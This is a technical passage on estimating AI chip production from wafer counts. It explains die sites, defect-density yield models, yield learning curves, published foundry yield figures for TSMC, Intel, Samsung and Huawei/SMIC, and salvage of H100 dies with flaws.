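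Estimators sometimes infer an unknown die area from the number of transistors, but this can produce large errors. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. Blackwell has 208 billion on two dies. At the H100's density, each die would measure about 1,060 square millimetres, but a lithography machine can print at most 858 in one exposure (the reticle limit). Blackwell's transistors must therefore be packed at least 23 per cent more densely than the H100's. An estimator who knew only that the dies were close to the reticle limit could have made a better estimate of 800 to 858 square millimetres each, which means 59 to 64 sites per wafer.

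Accelerators that combine different kinds of die need a separate calculation for each kind. Nvidia's Rubin moves the input and output circuits onto separate small dies, called chiplets, according to Epoch AI. AMD's MI450X stacks a 2 nm die on top of a 3 nm one. An estimator who treated the 2 nm and 3 nm wafers as separate sources of accelerators would count the same product twice. An estimator can also infer little from the area of one die about the others, which may come from different production lines.

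Wafer-scale chips such as the WSE-3, made by the American company Cerebras, are the extreme case. The WSE-3 measures 46,225 square millimetres and takes up most of a wafer. Cerebras exceeds the reticle limit by running wires across the lanes where a factory would normally cut, and the chip's design can work around flaws. The formula gives minus 1.6 sites for a chip this size, but the correct number is one. An estimator who knows which chips the wafers are for can be certain of the number of sites, but public figures may not show which chips they are. TSMC makes both the WSE-3 and the H100 with its 5 nm generation of technology and reports revenue from that generation as a single figure. Ten thousand wafers from that generation could carry about 670,000 H100 dies or 10,000 WSE-3s.

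## How defect density sets the share of dies that work

A wafer with room for 67 H100 dies will not produce 67 flawless ones, because every wafer leaves the factory with flaws, some of which are fatal to the die they land on. The defect-free yield is the share of die sites without a fatal flaw. It depends mainly on the die's area and the defect density (D), the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre.

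*Yield*, a LibreTexts textbook page, shows why die area matters with a drawing of a wafer that has six flaws and 21 dies. Each flaw hits a different die, so 15 dies work, or 71 per cent. If the designer makes the circuit 30 per cent smaller in each direction, 46 dies fit on the wafer, and the same six flaws leave 40 good ones, or 87 per cent. The share rises because a smaller die is less likely to contain a flaw. AI dies are at a disadvantage because they are large. An H100 die has about six times the area of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor.

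### What kills a die

Some flaws occur at random. A speck of dust can settle on the wafer, polishing can leave a scratch, and residue can block an etch so that unwanted material stays behind. Any of these may join two wires that should be separate or break a wire. Cleaner equipment and chemicals reduce random flaws, but no factory eliminates them all.

Systematic failures come from how a particular design behaves on a particular process. A certain arrangement of wires may print badly even on a spotless wafer, or a flaw on the mask may appear in every exposure. These failures tend to recur at the same place on the die or the wafer, and a change to the design or the mask can eliminate them. A larger die isn't necessarily more prone to them.

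A die with no flaw can still fail its test. Small variations in the process, such as in the number of impurity atoms in each transistor, change the voltage at which the transistors switch, so some dies run too slowly or use too much power. These parametric losses depend partly on the limits the designer sets, and a die too slow for a flagship product may be fast enough for a cheaper one.

Putting the three together gives:

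> yield = systematic yield × parametric yield × random-defect yield

Models based on defect density describe only the last factor, so using them alone in effect sets the other two to 100 per cent.

Testing adds a small error, because no test catches every fault. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), an open-source model of chip costs, includes a term for this. If 60 per cent of dies work and the test finds 95 per cent of the faulty ones, 62 per cent of all dies pass, and about one in thirty of those is faulty.

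### Why many flaws are harmless

Whether a flaw kills a die depends on its size and where it lands. In a set of parallel wires 20 nanometres wide and 20 nanometres apart, a round conducting particle causes a short if it bridges the gap between two wires. A particle 15 nanometres across is too small to do this. A particle 30 nanometres across bridges the gap only if its centre lands in the middle 10 nanometres of it. Since the pattern repeats every 40 nanometres, a particle of this size causes a short on a quarter of the area. The share rises to three-quarters for a particle 50 nanometres across, and to the whole area from 60 nanometres upwards.

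The critical area of a design is the area in which the centre of a flaw has to land to cause a failure. Flaws come in many sizes, so engineers average over them:

> critical area = ∫ A(x) f(x) dx

Here A(x) is the critical area, in which a flaw of size x is fatal, and f(x) describes how common flaws of that size are. The critical area is larger where wires are tightly packed than where there are few. Small flaws are usually far more common than large ones, so a process with finer wires and gaps makes many previously harmless flaws dangerous. The textbook drawing leaves out this effect of shrinking a circuit.

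Graening and colleagues assumed that the critical share of a die's area is 50 per cent for a 40 nm process, 64 per cent for 7 nm and 70 per cent for 3 nm. They chose these values to make older processes tolerate more defects in their model, and did not measure them on real designs.

Published defect densities may not be comparable, because some writers count all flaws and multiply by the critical area, while others count only fatal flaws and multiply by the whole area of the die. Graening and colleagues assume a density of 0.5 per square centimetre for 3 nm, counting all flaws. With a critical area of 70 per cent of the die, this is equivalent to 0.35 fatal flaws per square centimetre. From here on, D is the density of fatal flaws only.

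### The Poisson model

The simplest model treats flaws as landing independently, with every point on the wafer equally likely to be hit. Suppose n fatal flaws land on a wafer of area W. A particular die of area A escapes one of them with probability 1 − A/W, and escapes them all with probability (1 − A/W)ⁿ. The number of flaws is the defect density times the wafer's area, so n = D × W. When the die is small compared with the wafer, the result is very close to:

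> yield = exp(−D × A)

This is called the Poisson model, after the probability distribution for independent random events. The product D × A is the average number of fatal flaws per die. With a D of 0.1, a 300 mm wafer has about 71 fatal flaws, and an H100 die of 8.14 square centimetres has 0.81 on average. The exponential gives a yield of 44.3 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent for the exact expression. So a wafer with 67 sites and 71 fatal flaws still produces about 30 good dies, because some dies have several flaws and others have none.

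Under this model, doubling the area of a die squares its yield. If 70 per cent of dies of one size work, 49 per cent of dies twice as large will. An estimator who knows the yield of one die can therefore calculate the yield of another, without calculating D, by raising the known yield to the power of the second die's area divided by the first's.

An error in D also affects the calculated yield more for large dies than for small ones. If D is really 0.26 and an estimator uses a value 10 per cent higher, the calculated yield falls by about 4 per cent for a phone die of 137 square millimetres and by about 19 per cent for a die of 800 square millimetres.

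### Why clustering raises yield

Real defects cluster. According to the online text *yield models*, defect density varies widely from chip to chip, wafer to wafer and batch to batch, so the Poisson model underestimates yield when the die is large or the average die has more than one defect.

Clustering raises yield because further flaws on an already ruined die do no extra damage, and for a given average, more flaws in one place mean fewer elsewhere. For example, two wafers with 60 die sites each might have an overall average of one fatal flaw per die. If both wafers have the same density, the Poisson model gives a yield of 36.8 per cent, or 44 good dies in all. If the same total number of flaws is split unevenly, so that one wafer averages 0.2 per die and the other 1.8, their yields are 81.9 and 16.5 per cent, and together they produce 59 good dies.

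Murphy, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, brought this variation into yield calculations in *Cost-size optima of monolithic integrated circuits* (1964). To find how many components to put on one chip for the lowest cost, Murphy used a relationship between yield and area that allowed for differences in defect density from chip to chip. According to the abstract, the aim was to reveal cost trends, not to give accurate results for specific cases.

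The method is to apply the Poisson formula at every possible defect density and average the results, giving each density a weight f(D) according to how often it occurs:

> yield = ∫ exp(−D × A) f(D) dD

The answer depends on the shape of f. The formula that now carries Murphy's name uses a triangle, which rises from zero to a peak at the average density and falls back to zero at twice the average. Two independent quantities, each equally likely to take any value between zero and the average density, add up to exactly this triangle. The average over the triangle is therefore the product of two identical simpler averages:

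> yield = [(1 − exp(−D × A)) / (D × A)]²

D now stands for the average density. The triangle was a convenient approximation of a bell curve. Stapper (1991), in *On Murphy's yield integral*, showed that the approximation wasn't needed, and was already writing about the formula's "demise".

Its main successor was the negative binomial model, which Stapper, at IBM, and others had helped to develop. It replaces the triangle with a gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves that can be narrow or wide and that allow a few places to have very high densities. The average then becomes:

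> yield = (1 + D × A / α)^(−α)

The clustering parameter, α, sets how much the density varies, with a small α meaning strong clustering. The standard deviation of the density is D divided by the square root of α, or 71 per cent of the average when α is 2 and 45 per cent when α is 5. As α becomes very large, the variation disappears and the formula becomes the Poisson model. Murphy's triangle has a standard deviation of 41 per cent of the average, so its results are usually close to those of a negative binomial model with an α of 5 or 6.

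Recent work on chip costs mostly uses the negative binomial model. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) lists it as one of the two most widely used models. The other, Seeds's model, can be written in the same form, with the number of critical layers replacing α. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) prefers the negative binomial to the Poisson model because it accounts for defect clustering.

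There is less agreement on the value of α. Semiconductor Digest reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, uses 2, but adds that higher values better fit complex processes with many masks. Semiconductor Digest uses 5 in its own examples, partly because a higher value predicts a lower yield, which is safer for planning. The processes that make AI chips are among the most complex, so by this reasoning an α of 2 is probably too low for them.

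### From a phone die to an AI die

Epoch AI gives an example of how much the choice of model matters. It assumes a yield of 70 per cent for the 137-square-millimetre Kirin 9020, and calculates that the same defect density would give an 800-square-millimetre die a yield of 12 per cent.

Under the Poisson model, 70 per cent of phone dies work if D × A is 0.357, since exp(−0.357) is 0.70. Dividing 0.357 by the phone die's area of 1.37 square centimetres gives a D of 0.26 per square centimetre. At that density, an 800-square-millimetre die has 2.08 fatal flaws on average, and its yield is exp(−2.08), or 12.5 per cent. This matches Epoch AI's figure, so Epoch AI evidently used this model.

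The other models give the same 70 per cent yield at a slightly higher D, because clustered flaws spoil fewer dies. The table shows each model fitted to the phone die and then applied to larger dies.

| Model | D that fits the phone die | 137 square mm | 400 square mm | 665 square mm | 800 square mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.260 | 70% | 35.3% | 17.7% | 12.5% |
| Murphy | 0.269 | 70% | 37.6% | 21.7% | 16.9% |
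| Negative binomial, α = 5 | 0.270 | 70% | 37.6% | 21.6% | 16.6% |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 0.285 | 70% | 40.6% | 26.4% | 21.8% |

The highest yield estimate for the 800-square-millimetre die is 1.75 times the lowest. With 64 die sites per wafer, 10,000 wafers would produce about 80,000 defect-free dies under the Poisson model, 108,000 under Murphy's model and 140,000 under the negative binomial model with an α of 2.

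With the same D of 0.26, all the models give the phone die a yield between 70 and 72 per cent, and no outsider knows its yield precisely enough to tell which model is right. The models' yields differ clearly only when the average die has more than about one fatal flaw, so the choice of model matters much less at a cleaner factory. At a D of 0.1, the Poisson model gives the large die a yield of 45 per cent, Murphy's gives 47 and the negative binomial with an α of 2 gives 51.

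For a complex process, about 17 per cent seems the best single estimate for Epoch AI's example, but further assumptions could change it. One is that the negative binomial calculation uses the same α for the small die and the large one, which is correct only if the dirty and clean patches on a wafer are larger than either die. If the patches are smaller than 800 square millimetres, each large die averages over several of them. The large dies then differ less from one another, and their yield falls towards the Poisson figure.

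The calculation also assumes that random flaws caused every phone die failure. Suppose instead that a tenth of the phone dies fail for systematic or parametric reasons unrelated to area. The share of dies that survive random flaws is then 77.8 per cent, since 0.9 × 0.778 is 0.70, and D falls to 0.18. If the large die loses the same tenth, the Poisson model gives it an overall yield of 21 per cent instead of 12.5. This modest assumption changes the answer almost as much as switching from the Poisson model to strong clustering.

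These differences grow when a product needs several good dies at once. Epoch AI extends its example to Huawei's plan to stack two logic dies. If the factory joins the dies without testing them first, half of the phone-sized stacks and about 1 per cent of the large ones would work. Epoch AI concludes that the phone chip would have 30 times the throughput. Under the negative binomial model with an α of 2, nearly 5 per cent of the large stacks would work, and the advantage would shrink to about 10 times.

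### Published defect densities

Foundries rarely publish defect densities as absolute numbers. A commonly quoted figure for TSMC's 7 nm process is 0.09 defects per square centimetre. Defect density falls as a factory gains experience, so this figure describes the process at only one stage, but it is a useful benchmark for a well-run production line. At that density, the Poisson model gives a yield of 49 per cent for an 800-square-millimetre die and 88 per cent for a phone processor. These yields are close to the range of 50 to 85 per cent that Epoch AI takes as typical for advanced nodes, although that range may include dies with flaws that their makers can work around.

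Researchers who model chip costs have to assume a defect density, and their values differ widely. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, Du, Huang and Zardini (2026) draw many random pairs of D and α from assumed ranges and calculate the yield for each pair. The table compares their ranges with the other values. Its last column uses the Poisson model for every row to show the yield each density would give for a large AI die.

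| Source | Process | D (per square cm) | α | Poisson yield at 800 square mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 65 nm | 0.10 to 0.20 | 1 to 3 | 20 to 45% |
| Du and colleagues | 45 nm | 0.08 to 0.15 | 4 to 8 | 30 to 53% |
| Du and colleagues | 28 nm | 0.03 to 0.05 | 2 to 5 | 67 to 79% |
| Commonly quoted | TSMC 7 nm | 0.09 | Not given | 49% |
| Implied by Epoch AI's example | Kirin 9020 | 0.26 | None (Poisson) | 12.5% |
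| Graening and colleagues | 7 nm | 0.32 | Not given | 8% |
| Graening and colleagues | 3 nm | 0.35 | Not given | 6% |

Graening and colleagues describe their defect density as good for a mature process, yet it is more than three times the figure quoted for TSMC's 7 nm. They had no comprehensive data for each process, so they assumed the same defect density from 3 nm to 40 nm and varied only the critical area. This is reasonable for comparing the costs of different designs, the purpose of their model, but a poor basis for estimating how many chips a particular factory made. The values of α from Du and colleagues don't rise steadily as processes get more complex, which suggests that an estimator should treat α as uncertain and not infer it from the age of the process.

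Public evidence on the defect density of TSMC's newest processes is only relative. In April 2025 TSMC showed a chart comparing the defect density of its 2 nm process with that of earlier generations, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports. According to TSMC, the 2 nm process had a lower density two quarters before mass production than the 3 nm, 5 nm and 7 nm processes had at the same stage. The chart doesn't give absolute values, so nobody can calculate a yield from it. Tom's Hardware also describes the 2 nm curve as starting above that of the 5 nm generation and then closely following that of 3 nm, which is less flattering than TSMC's summary.

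An estimator working on a 3 nm accelerator such as Nvidia's Rubin therefore has to use the defect density of an older process. If the true density is between 0.07 and 0.15 defects per square centimetre, the Poisson yield of an 800-square-millimetre die is between 30 and 57 per cent.

### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

Chip designers can respond to a high defect density by making their dies smaller. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, but for the 950 Huawei is expected to rely much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature.

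The area of good silicon per wafer is a fairer measure of the benefit than a count of dies, which would automatically favour the smaller die. The table uses the Poisson model and the best drawn layouts, which have 82 sites for the larger die and 148 for the smaller. It compares a D of 0.1, close to the figure quoted for TSMC's 7 nm process, with the 0.26 from the Kirin example. Published estimates of SMIC's yields vary widely, so 0.26 is only an illustration.

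| D (per square cm) | Die area (square mm) | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Good silicon per wafer (square cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 665 | 51% | 42 | 280 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 67% | 99 | 397 |
| 0.26 | 665 | 18% | 15 | 97 |
| 0.26 | 400 | 35% | 52 | 209 |

The smaller die gives 42 per cent more good silicon per wafer at the lower defect density and 116 per cent more at the higher. Even with no defects, the gain would be about 9 per cent, because smaller dies waste less of the wafer's edge. The negative binomial model with an α of 2 reduces the gains to 34 and 63 per cent, because clustering of defects raises the yield of large dies more than that of small ones. Under both models, factories with more defects gain more from smaller dies.

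The number of accelerators rises faster than the area of good silicon because each Ascend 950 uses less silicon than a 910C. Each accelerator has two dies, so before packaging losses, one wafer at a D of 0.26 would supply enough for 7 of the 910C or 26 of the 950. An estimator who used the 910C's yield and die size for the 950 would underestimate its production by nearly three-quarters.

Smaller dies don't fully make up for a worse factory. If Huawei moved from a factory with a D of 0.1 to one with a D of 0.26 and kept the larger die, its good silicon per wafer would fall from 280 to 97 square centimetres. Switching to the smaller die would raise that to 209, still a quarter below the starting point.

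Yield may not be the only reason Huawei moved to smaller dies. SMIC makes the 950's dies on its N+3 process, which is newer and denser than its earlier 7 nm processes, so Huawei can fit more transistors into the same area. But Huawei could also have kept the dies large and built a much more powerful chip. Its decision not to do so makes more sense if large dies were too expensive to make.

Yield alone would favour dies much smaller than 400 square millimetres. Graening and colleagues compared the cost of different ways to split a hypothetical 800-square-millimetre chip. At 3 nm, the cheapest arrangement they show has nine dies of 88 square millimetres, and at 40 nm it has four of 200. Cost limits how far designers can split a chip, because the separate dies need extra circuits to communicate with each other and each additional die makes assembly more expensive.

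Huawei may soon have to give up some of the yield it gained. It plans for the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to have four times the performance of the Ascend 950, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise transistor density by only about 20 per cent. Most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. At a D of 0.26, going back to dies of 665 square millimetres would cut the working silicon from each wafer by more than half. Adding more small dies would avoid that loss, but each added die would be another part of the package that could fail.

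## How yield rises as a factory gains experience

A factory's defect density on a new process can fall by more than half within a year. Engineers call the work of reducing it yield learning. ITRS's *Yield Enhancement* (2003), part of a roadmap that chipmakers once wrote together to coordinate their research, assumes that 30 per cent of dies work when a process enters production and 80 per cent when it matures. To estimate a year's output, an outsider needs to know how far yield had risen by each month.

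### How engineers find and fix the causes

Between processing steps, inspection machines scan some wafers for particles, scratches and badly printed patterns. ITRS assumed that a factory would inspect a tenth of its wafers at each patterned layer, so an average wafer would go through about three inspections.

Many faults are invisible. A connection between two layers can look normal but carry too little current. To catch these faults, factories print test structures in the cutting lanes or on special test chips. One common structure is a chain of thousands of identical connections. If the chain doesn't conduct, engineers know which kind of connection is at fault. Blocks of memory are also useful because engineers can use a failed cell's address to locate it on the die.

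Next they trace the fault to its source. If most of the bad wafers passed through the same etching machine, they clean or adjust that machine. If the failure recurs at the same spot on every die, they suspect the mask or the design. Sometimes they have to take a failed die apart layer by layer under an electron microscope. They then have to test the fix, because changing one step can cause problems at another.

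Early on, systematic failures often limit yield, according to ITRS, and a single fix can prevent a large share of the dies from failing. Later gains come from removing sources of random defects one at a time, so defect density usually falls quickly at first and then levels off.

### Why each round takes months

The full electrical test comes at the end of the line, so a complete round of learning takes at least as long as processing a wafer. ITRS allowed a day and a half for each mask layer, or 43.5 days per wafer in 2003 and 52.5 days by 2008. That gives 8.4 rounds a year in 2003 and 7 by 2008. To raise yield from 30 to 80 per cent in one year, each round would have to add about 6 percentage points at the 2003 pace and about 7 at the 2008 pace. If four new faults also appear during the year and each takes a full round to trace and fix, only 4.4 rounds remain for general improvement at the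 2003 pace and 3 at the 2008 pace. Each remaining round would then have to add about 11 points in the first case and 17 in the second.

Today's advanced wafers take about three months to make, which allows only four rounds a year. If each new fault took one round, four faults would use up the year. Factories still improve because engineers work on many problems at once and don't always wait for the final test. In what is known as a short loop, they can send wafers through only the steps they are studying. In a Semiconductor Digest article, KLA-Tencor, which makes inspection equipment, promoted combining special test chips with electron-beam inspection partway down the line, which it said cut a round from weeks or months to days.

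The delay also lets a fault affect more wafers. A factory that starts 10,000 wafers a month has about 30,000 in progress at any time. If a fault arises in one of the first steps, nearly all 30,000 may have it by the time the first bad wafer reaches the final test.

A shortage of inspection machines also slows learning. Finding smaller flaws tends to take longer. ITRS called for machines that could scan at least 300 square centimetres an hour for research and 3,000 for volume production. At those minimum speeds, scanning a 300 mm wafer takes more than two hours in research and about 14 minutes in production. A factory with too few machines has to check fewer wafers or miss smaller flaws. ITRS warned that learning would suffer if process complexity grew faster than the volume of inspection data. Export controls on inspection machines could therefore hold back yields at a company like SMIC without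 reducing the number of wafers it processes. Controls on processing tools could have a similar effect, because engineers who trace a fault to an old machine may be unable to replace it. The size of these effects is hard to judge from outside.

### Learning over time or over wafers

A simple model assumes that defect density falls towards a floor:

> D(t) = D_final + (D_start − D_final) × exp(−t/τ)

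D_start is the defect density when production begins, and D_final is the level the process eventually settles at. Over each period of length τ, the time constant, the gap between the current density and D_final shrinks to 37 per cent of its previous size. The table shows Poisson yields for a small die and a large one, using a D_start of 0.5 per square centimetre, a D_final of 0.1 and a τ of six months.

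| Months | D (per square cm) | Yield, 100 square mm | Yield, 800 square mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 61% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 71% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 78% | 14% |
| 12 | 0.15 | 86% | 29% |
| 24 | 0.11 | 90% | 42% |

Large dies gain far more yield from learning than small dies do, and the gains come later. Between the sixth month and the twenty-fourth, the small die's yield rises by about a sixth, while the large die's triples. Yields of AI chips may therefore still be rising after those of phone chips on the same process have levelled off.

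Six months is a plausible τ for a modern process, though the evidence is thin. Digital Citizen's *Intel 14A Defect Density Progress Could Point to an Earlier 2028 Launch* gives a reported defect density of 0.5 for Intel's next process, 14A, in June 2026, and a target of 0.1 to 0.2 by early 2027. If the floor is 0.1, falling from 0.5 to 0.2 in eight months implies a τ of just under six months. The 0.2 is a target for a process still in development, so the real τ could be longer.

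Early data are a poor guide to the floor. A process with a floor of 0.2 and a τ of four months would start at 0.5 and reach 0.34 after three months, just like the process in the table, but the yield of its large dies would level off at 20 per cent instead of 45 per cent.

The other common model counts wafers instead of months. Traditional learning curves in manufacturing are power functions of cumulative output, as *Yield learning curve models in semiconductor manufacturing* notes. Applied to defects, this gives:

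> D(N) = D₁ × N^(−b)

N is the number of wafers completed so far, in thousands, and D₁ is the density after the first thousand. If b is 0.32, every doubling of N cuts the density by 20 per cent.

Whether learning depends on time or on the number of wafers produced matters most for a small producer. Suppose one factory completes 5,000 wafers a month and another completes 20,000 on the same process. If learning depends only on time, both have the same defect density after a year. If it depends on wafers, the larger factory is two doublings ahead in cumulative output and its defect density is 36 per cent lower. When the smaller factory has 0.25 defects per square centimetre, the larger has 0.16, and its yield on an 800-square-millimetre die is 28 per cent, compared with 14 per cent at the smaller factory.

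Neither model explains why yield rises. Hatch and Mowery, in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yields rose through deliberate work to raise them, not just as a by-product of volume. More wafers give engineers more failures to study, but the engineers still have to study them. *Yield learning curve models in semiconductor manufacturing* combines cumulative output, elapsed time and production rate in one model, and multiplies separate learning curves for individual process steps. This approach seems closer to how factories work, but outsiders rarely have the data to fit it.

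### How much factories differ

The best comparison across companies is an old one, *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996). It used records that Berkeley researchers had collected from factories around the world to compare each new process's defect density in its first quarter of production with its average rate of improvement afterwards. Both varied widely. Factories that started with high defect densities found it hard to catch up, especially on the processes with the finest features. The paper quotes one manager as saying that "every new module will have at least one major problem to solve", where a module is a group of related process steps.

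They also compared eight processes for making 4-megabit DRAM memory chips. For each month they calculated how much more a working chip cost than it would have at the best yield in the group. They assumed that a wafer cost $1,000, or about $15 per chip before yield losses. One process had an extra cost of $1,466 per chip in its second month, which implies that only about 1 per cent of its chips worked. The extra cost was down to $9 by the seventh month, rose to $51 in the ninth and was zero in the eleventh, when the process had the best yield of all. A process could therefore recover from a very poor start, but a smooth curve fitted to this one's first seven months would not have predicted the rise in the ninth.

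Some of the variation came from how companies organised the work. New processes did better when a company developed them in a dedicated facility near its main factory, with identical equipment in both. Hatch and Mowery explain that some of what engineers learn applies only where they learned it, so companies lose some of that knowledge when they move a process. They also found that a new process slows learning on older ones by drawing engineers away. But large differences between companies remained after Appleyard and colleagues allowed for these practices, so using one company's τ for another is risky.

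TSMC says it has largely overcome the problem of moving a process between factories. *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* (Nenni, 2026) summarises a presentation in which the company said its overseas factories achieve yields comparable to those in Taiwan, but the summary gives no numbers.

### The curves TSMC has shown

TSMC's 7 nm process had 0.09 defects per square centimetre three quarters after volume production began, according to *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* (Cutress, 2020). In August 2020 TSMC showed plots comparing 5 nm with 7 nm at the same stage of development. Cutress put 5 nm at about 0.10 to 0.11 at that point, and TSMC expected it to drop below 0.10 in the following quarter.

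One of those plots had a logarithmic vertical scale and the other a linear one. A fall from 1 to 0.1 looks as large as a fall from 0.1 to 0.01 on a logarithmic scale, but ten times as large on a linear scale. If a chart has no numbers on the axis, a reader needs to know which scale it uses before drawing conclusions from the slope.

TSMC's later disclosures have been less specific. In 2024 it said that N3E, the second version of its 3 nm process, had about the same defect density as 5 nm at the same age (Shilov 2024, *TSMC*). The April 2025 chart had no absolute values and ran from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after it. According to Tom's Hardware, the 5 nm curve fell fastest early on and the 7 nm curve more gradually. The picture in that article is a redrawing made with an AI image generator, so measurements taken from its curves would be unreliable. TweakTown's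 *TSMC's new 2nm node progressing smoothly* describes 2 nm as level with 5 nm and ahead of 3 nm and 7 nm. Nenni reports that in April 2026 TSMC again claimed an improved learning curve for 2 nm without giving figures.

Even a fully labelled chart would need careful interpretation, because TSMC decides when to declare the start of mass production. A company that waited an extra quarter would show a lower defect density at every point on the chart.

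TSMC attributes its fast learning to large volumes and to the variety of products on each process, since different designs expose different faults. It also applies lessons from one generation to the next. WikiChip's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging* describes the short-lived 10 nm process as largely a way to learn how to improve yield, and reports that defect density then fell faster on 7 nm than on any earlier process.

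The newest numbers come from test chips. TSMC said in July 2026 that its A14 process, due for mass production in the second half of 2028, was yielding close to 90 per cent on a 256-megabit block of SRAM, a fast type of memory, up from just over 80 per cent in April. The 2 nm process passed 50 per cent on such a chip in April 2023 and 80 per cent in April 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*. A14 therefore reached 80 per cent more than two years before planned production, compared with about 20 months for 2 nm. These yields are for a small, very repetitive structure, and a commercial processor's would be different.

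### Slower progress at Intel and Samsung

In *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A*, Intel vice president Sell put the defect density of the company's 18A process below 0.40 defects per square centimetre in 2024. At 0.40, the Poisson model gives a yield of 67 per cent for a die of 100 square millimetres and 4 per cent for one of 800. But when Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive in March 2025, he was unhappy with both the level of product yields and their erratic progress, according to remarks by Intel's John Pitzer quoted in Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress*.

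By November 2025 yields had been rising steadily by about 7 per cent a month for seven or eight months, according to TrendForce's *Intel's Two-Front Push* (2025). Pitzer called that the industry average for a new process. The reports don't give a starting yield or make clear whether the 7 per cent is a relative gain or a rise in percentage points. It is probably a relative gain, which would take a yield of 30 per cent to 59 per cent in ten months, whereas a rise of 7 points a month would take it to 100 per cent.

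In mid-2026, TechSpot relayed an analyst firm's view that defect density on Intel's 18A process had probably reached the lower end of the 0.1 to 0.2 range typical of mature processes. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* is more cautious, noting that consistent results from wafer to wafer don't prove that defect density has reached its target. Intel's finance chief has since said that defects on 14A are falling faster than on any process since 22 nm. TrendForce's *Intel CFO Says 14A Defect Reduction Fastest Since 22nm* (2026) adds that this describes how fast defects are falling, not how many remain, and that inspection has changed so much in 16 years that the defect counts for the two processes may not include the same things.

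Samsung publishes no yields, so outsiders depend on leaks to the Korean press. *Samsung Reportedly Starts Exynos 2600 Mass Production, Yield Estimated to Reach 50%* (TrendForce, 2025) relays a report that yield on Samsung's 2 nm process, measured on a phone processor, rose from about 30 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 to about 50 per cent by September. SamMobile (2026) cites a later report that yield had passed 50 per cent. But Wccftech puts yield at only 20 per cent in the second half of 2025, rising to 60 per cent in 2026. Estimates for late 2025 could therefore differ by a factor of 2.5, depending on whether they use 20 or 50 per cent.

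### Which date, product and version

Some of these conflicts may come from figures that measure different things. A yield figure is also hard to interpret without a date, because at Pitzer's rate of 7 per cent a month, a six-month-old figure understates the current yield by a third.

A yield figure is also specific to a product. TSMC reported an 80 per cent yield on a small 5 nm test chip before the process entered volume production. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* calculated that this implied 1.271 defects per square centimetre and a yield of 32 per cent on a 100-square-millimetre phone processor. The same calculation, which matches Murphy's formula, gives a yield of 1 per cent for an 800-square-millimetre die. By 2019 TSMC was reporting separate defect densities for mobile chips and for high-performance dies of 250 square millimetres or more, according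 to WikiChip.

Foundries keep revising their processes, so a press report about "3 nm yield" could refer to any of three TSMC versions: the original, N3E or N3P. N3E has fewer of the most difficult layers than the original, which makes it easier to manufacture but slightly less dense. TSMC said in 2024 that N3E's successor, N3P, yielded nearly as well, but ComputerBase later reported that N3P was struggling.

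A new design on an old process usually starts with a lower yield than the designs already running on it. The factory has already removed many sources of random defects, but the new chip has its own patterns that may print badly and its own limits on speed and power. Suppose 45 per cent of large dies escape random defects, but systematic faults in the new design ruin 30 per cent of those. The starting yield is then about 31 per cent. If engineers reduce the systematic loss to 5 per cent, the yield rises to 43 per cent without any change in defect density. Redesigns that only shrink an existing chip tend to go more smoothly, as Appleyard and colleagues found with memory chips.

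### Averaging yield over a year

When production and yield rise together, most of the year's wafers come from the later months, when yield is higher. The correct average weights each month's yield by the wafers completed in that month:

> average yield = sum of (wafers × yield) ÷ sum of wafers

Suppose that over a year yield rises evenly from 20 to 40 per cent while output rises evenly from 5,000 to 15,000 wafers a month. The factory completes 120,000 wafers, and the weighted average yield is about 32 per cent. The table shows the number of working dies if each wafer has 60 die sites.

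| Method | Working dies | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average yield | 2.28 million | None |
| Opening yield, 20% | 1.44 million | −37% |
| Midpoint yield, 30% | 2.16 million | −5% |
| Closing yield, 40% | 2.88 million | +26% |
| Closing yield and closing wafer rate | 4.32 million | +89% |

The last row adds the error of multiplying a year-end wafer rate by 12. This mistake is easy to make because press reports about a growing factory tend to give its latest yield and latest capacity together.

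The midpoint works well here only because yield rises in a straight line. If most of the improvement came early and yield reached 36 per cent by mid-year, the weighted average would be about 36 per cent. If most of it came late and yield was still 24 per cent at mid-year, the average would be about 27 per cent. With the same opening and closing yields, the factory could have made between 1.95 million and 2.58 million working dies. A reliable yield figure from the middle of the year would remove much of that uncertainty.

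## Salvage and binning: selling dies that have flaws

At a defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre, 56 per cent of dies the size of an H100 have at least one flaw that breaks a circuit. On plausible assumptions, Nvidia can still sell about half of these flawed dies. Most of an AI die consists of one block of circuitry repeated many times, so the maker can switch off a broken block and sell the die with the remaining blocks working, which is called salvage. The yield models used so far are too strict for AI chips because they count every die with such a flaw as lost.

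### Blocks in the design and blocks in the product

Nvidia calls its repeated block a streaming multiprocessor, or SM. Each SM has its own arithmetic units and a small local memory. According to NVIDIA (2022), the full H100 design has 144 SMs, in eight clusters of nine pairs each. No H100 on sale has all 144. The SXM version, a module that plugs into Nvidia's server boards, has 132. The PCIe version, a card for ordinary server slots, has 114.

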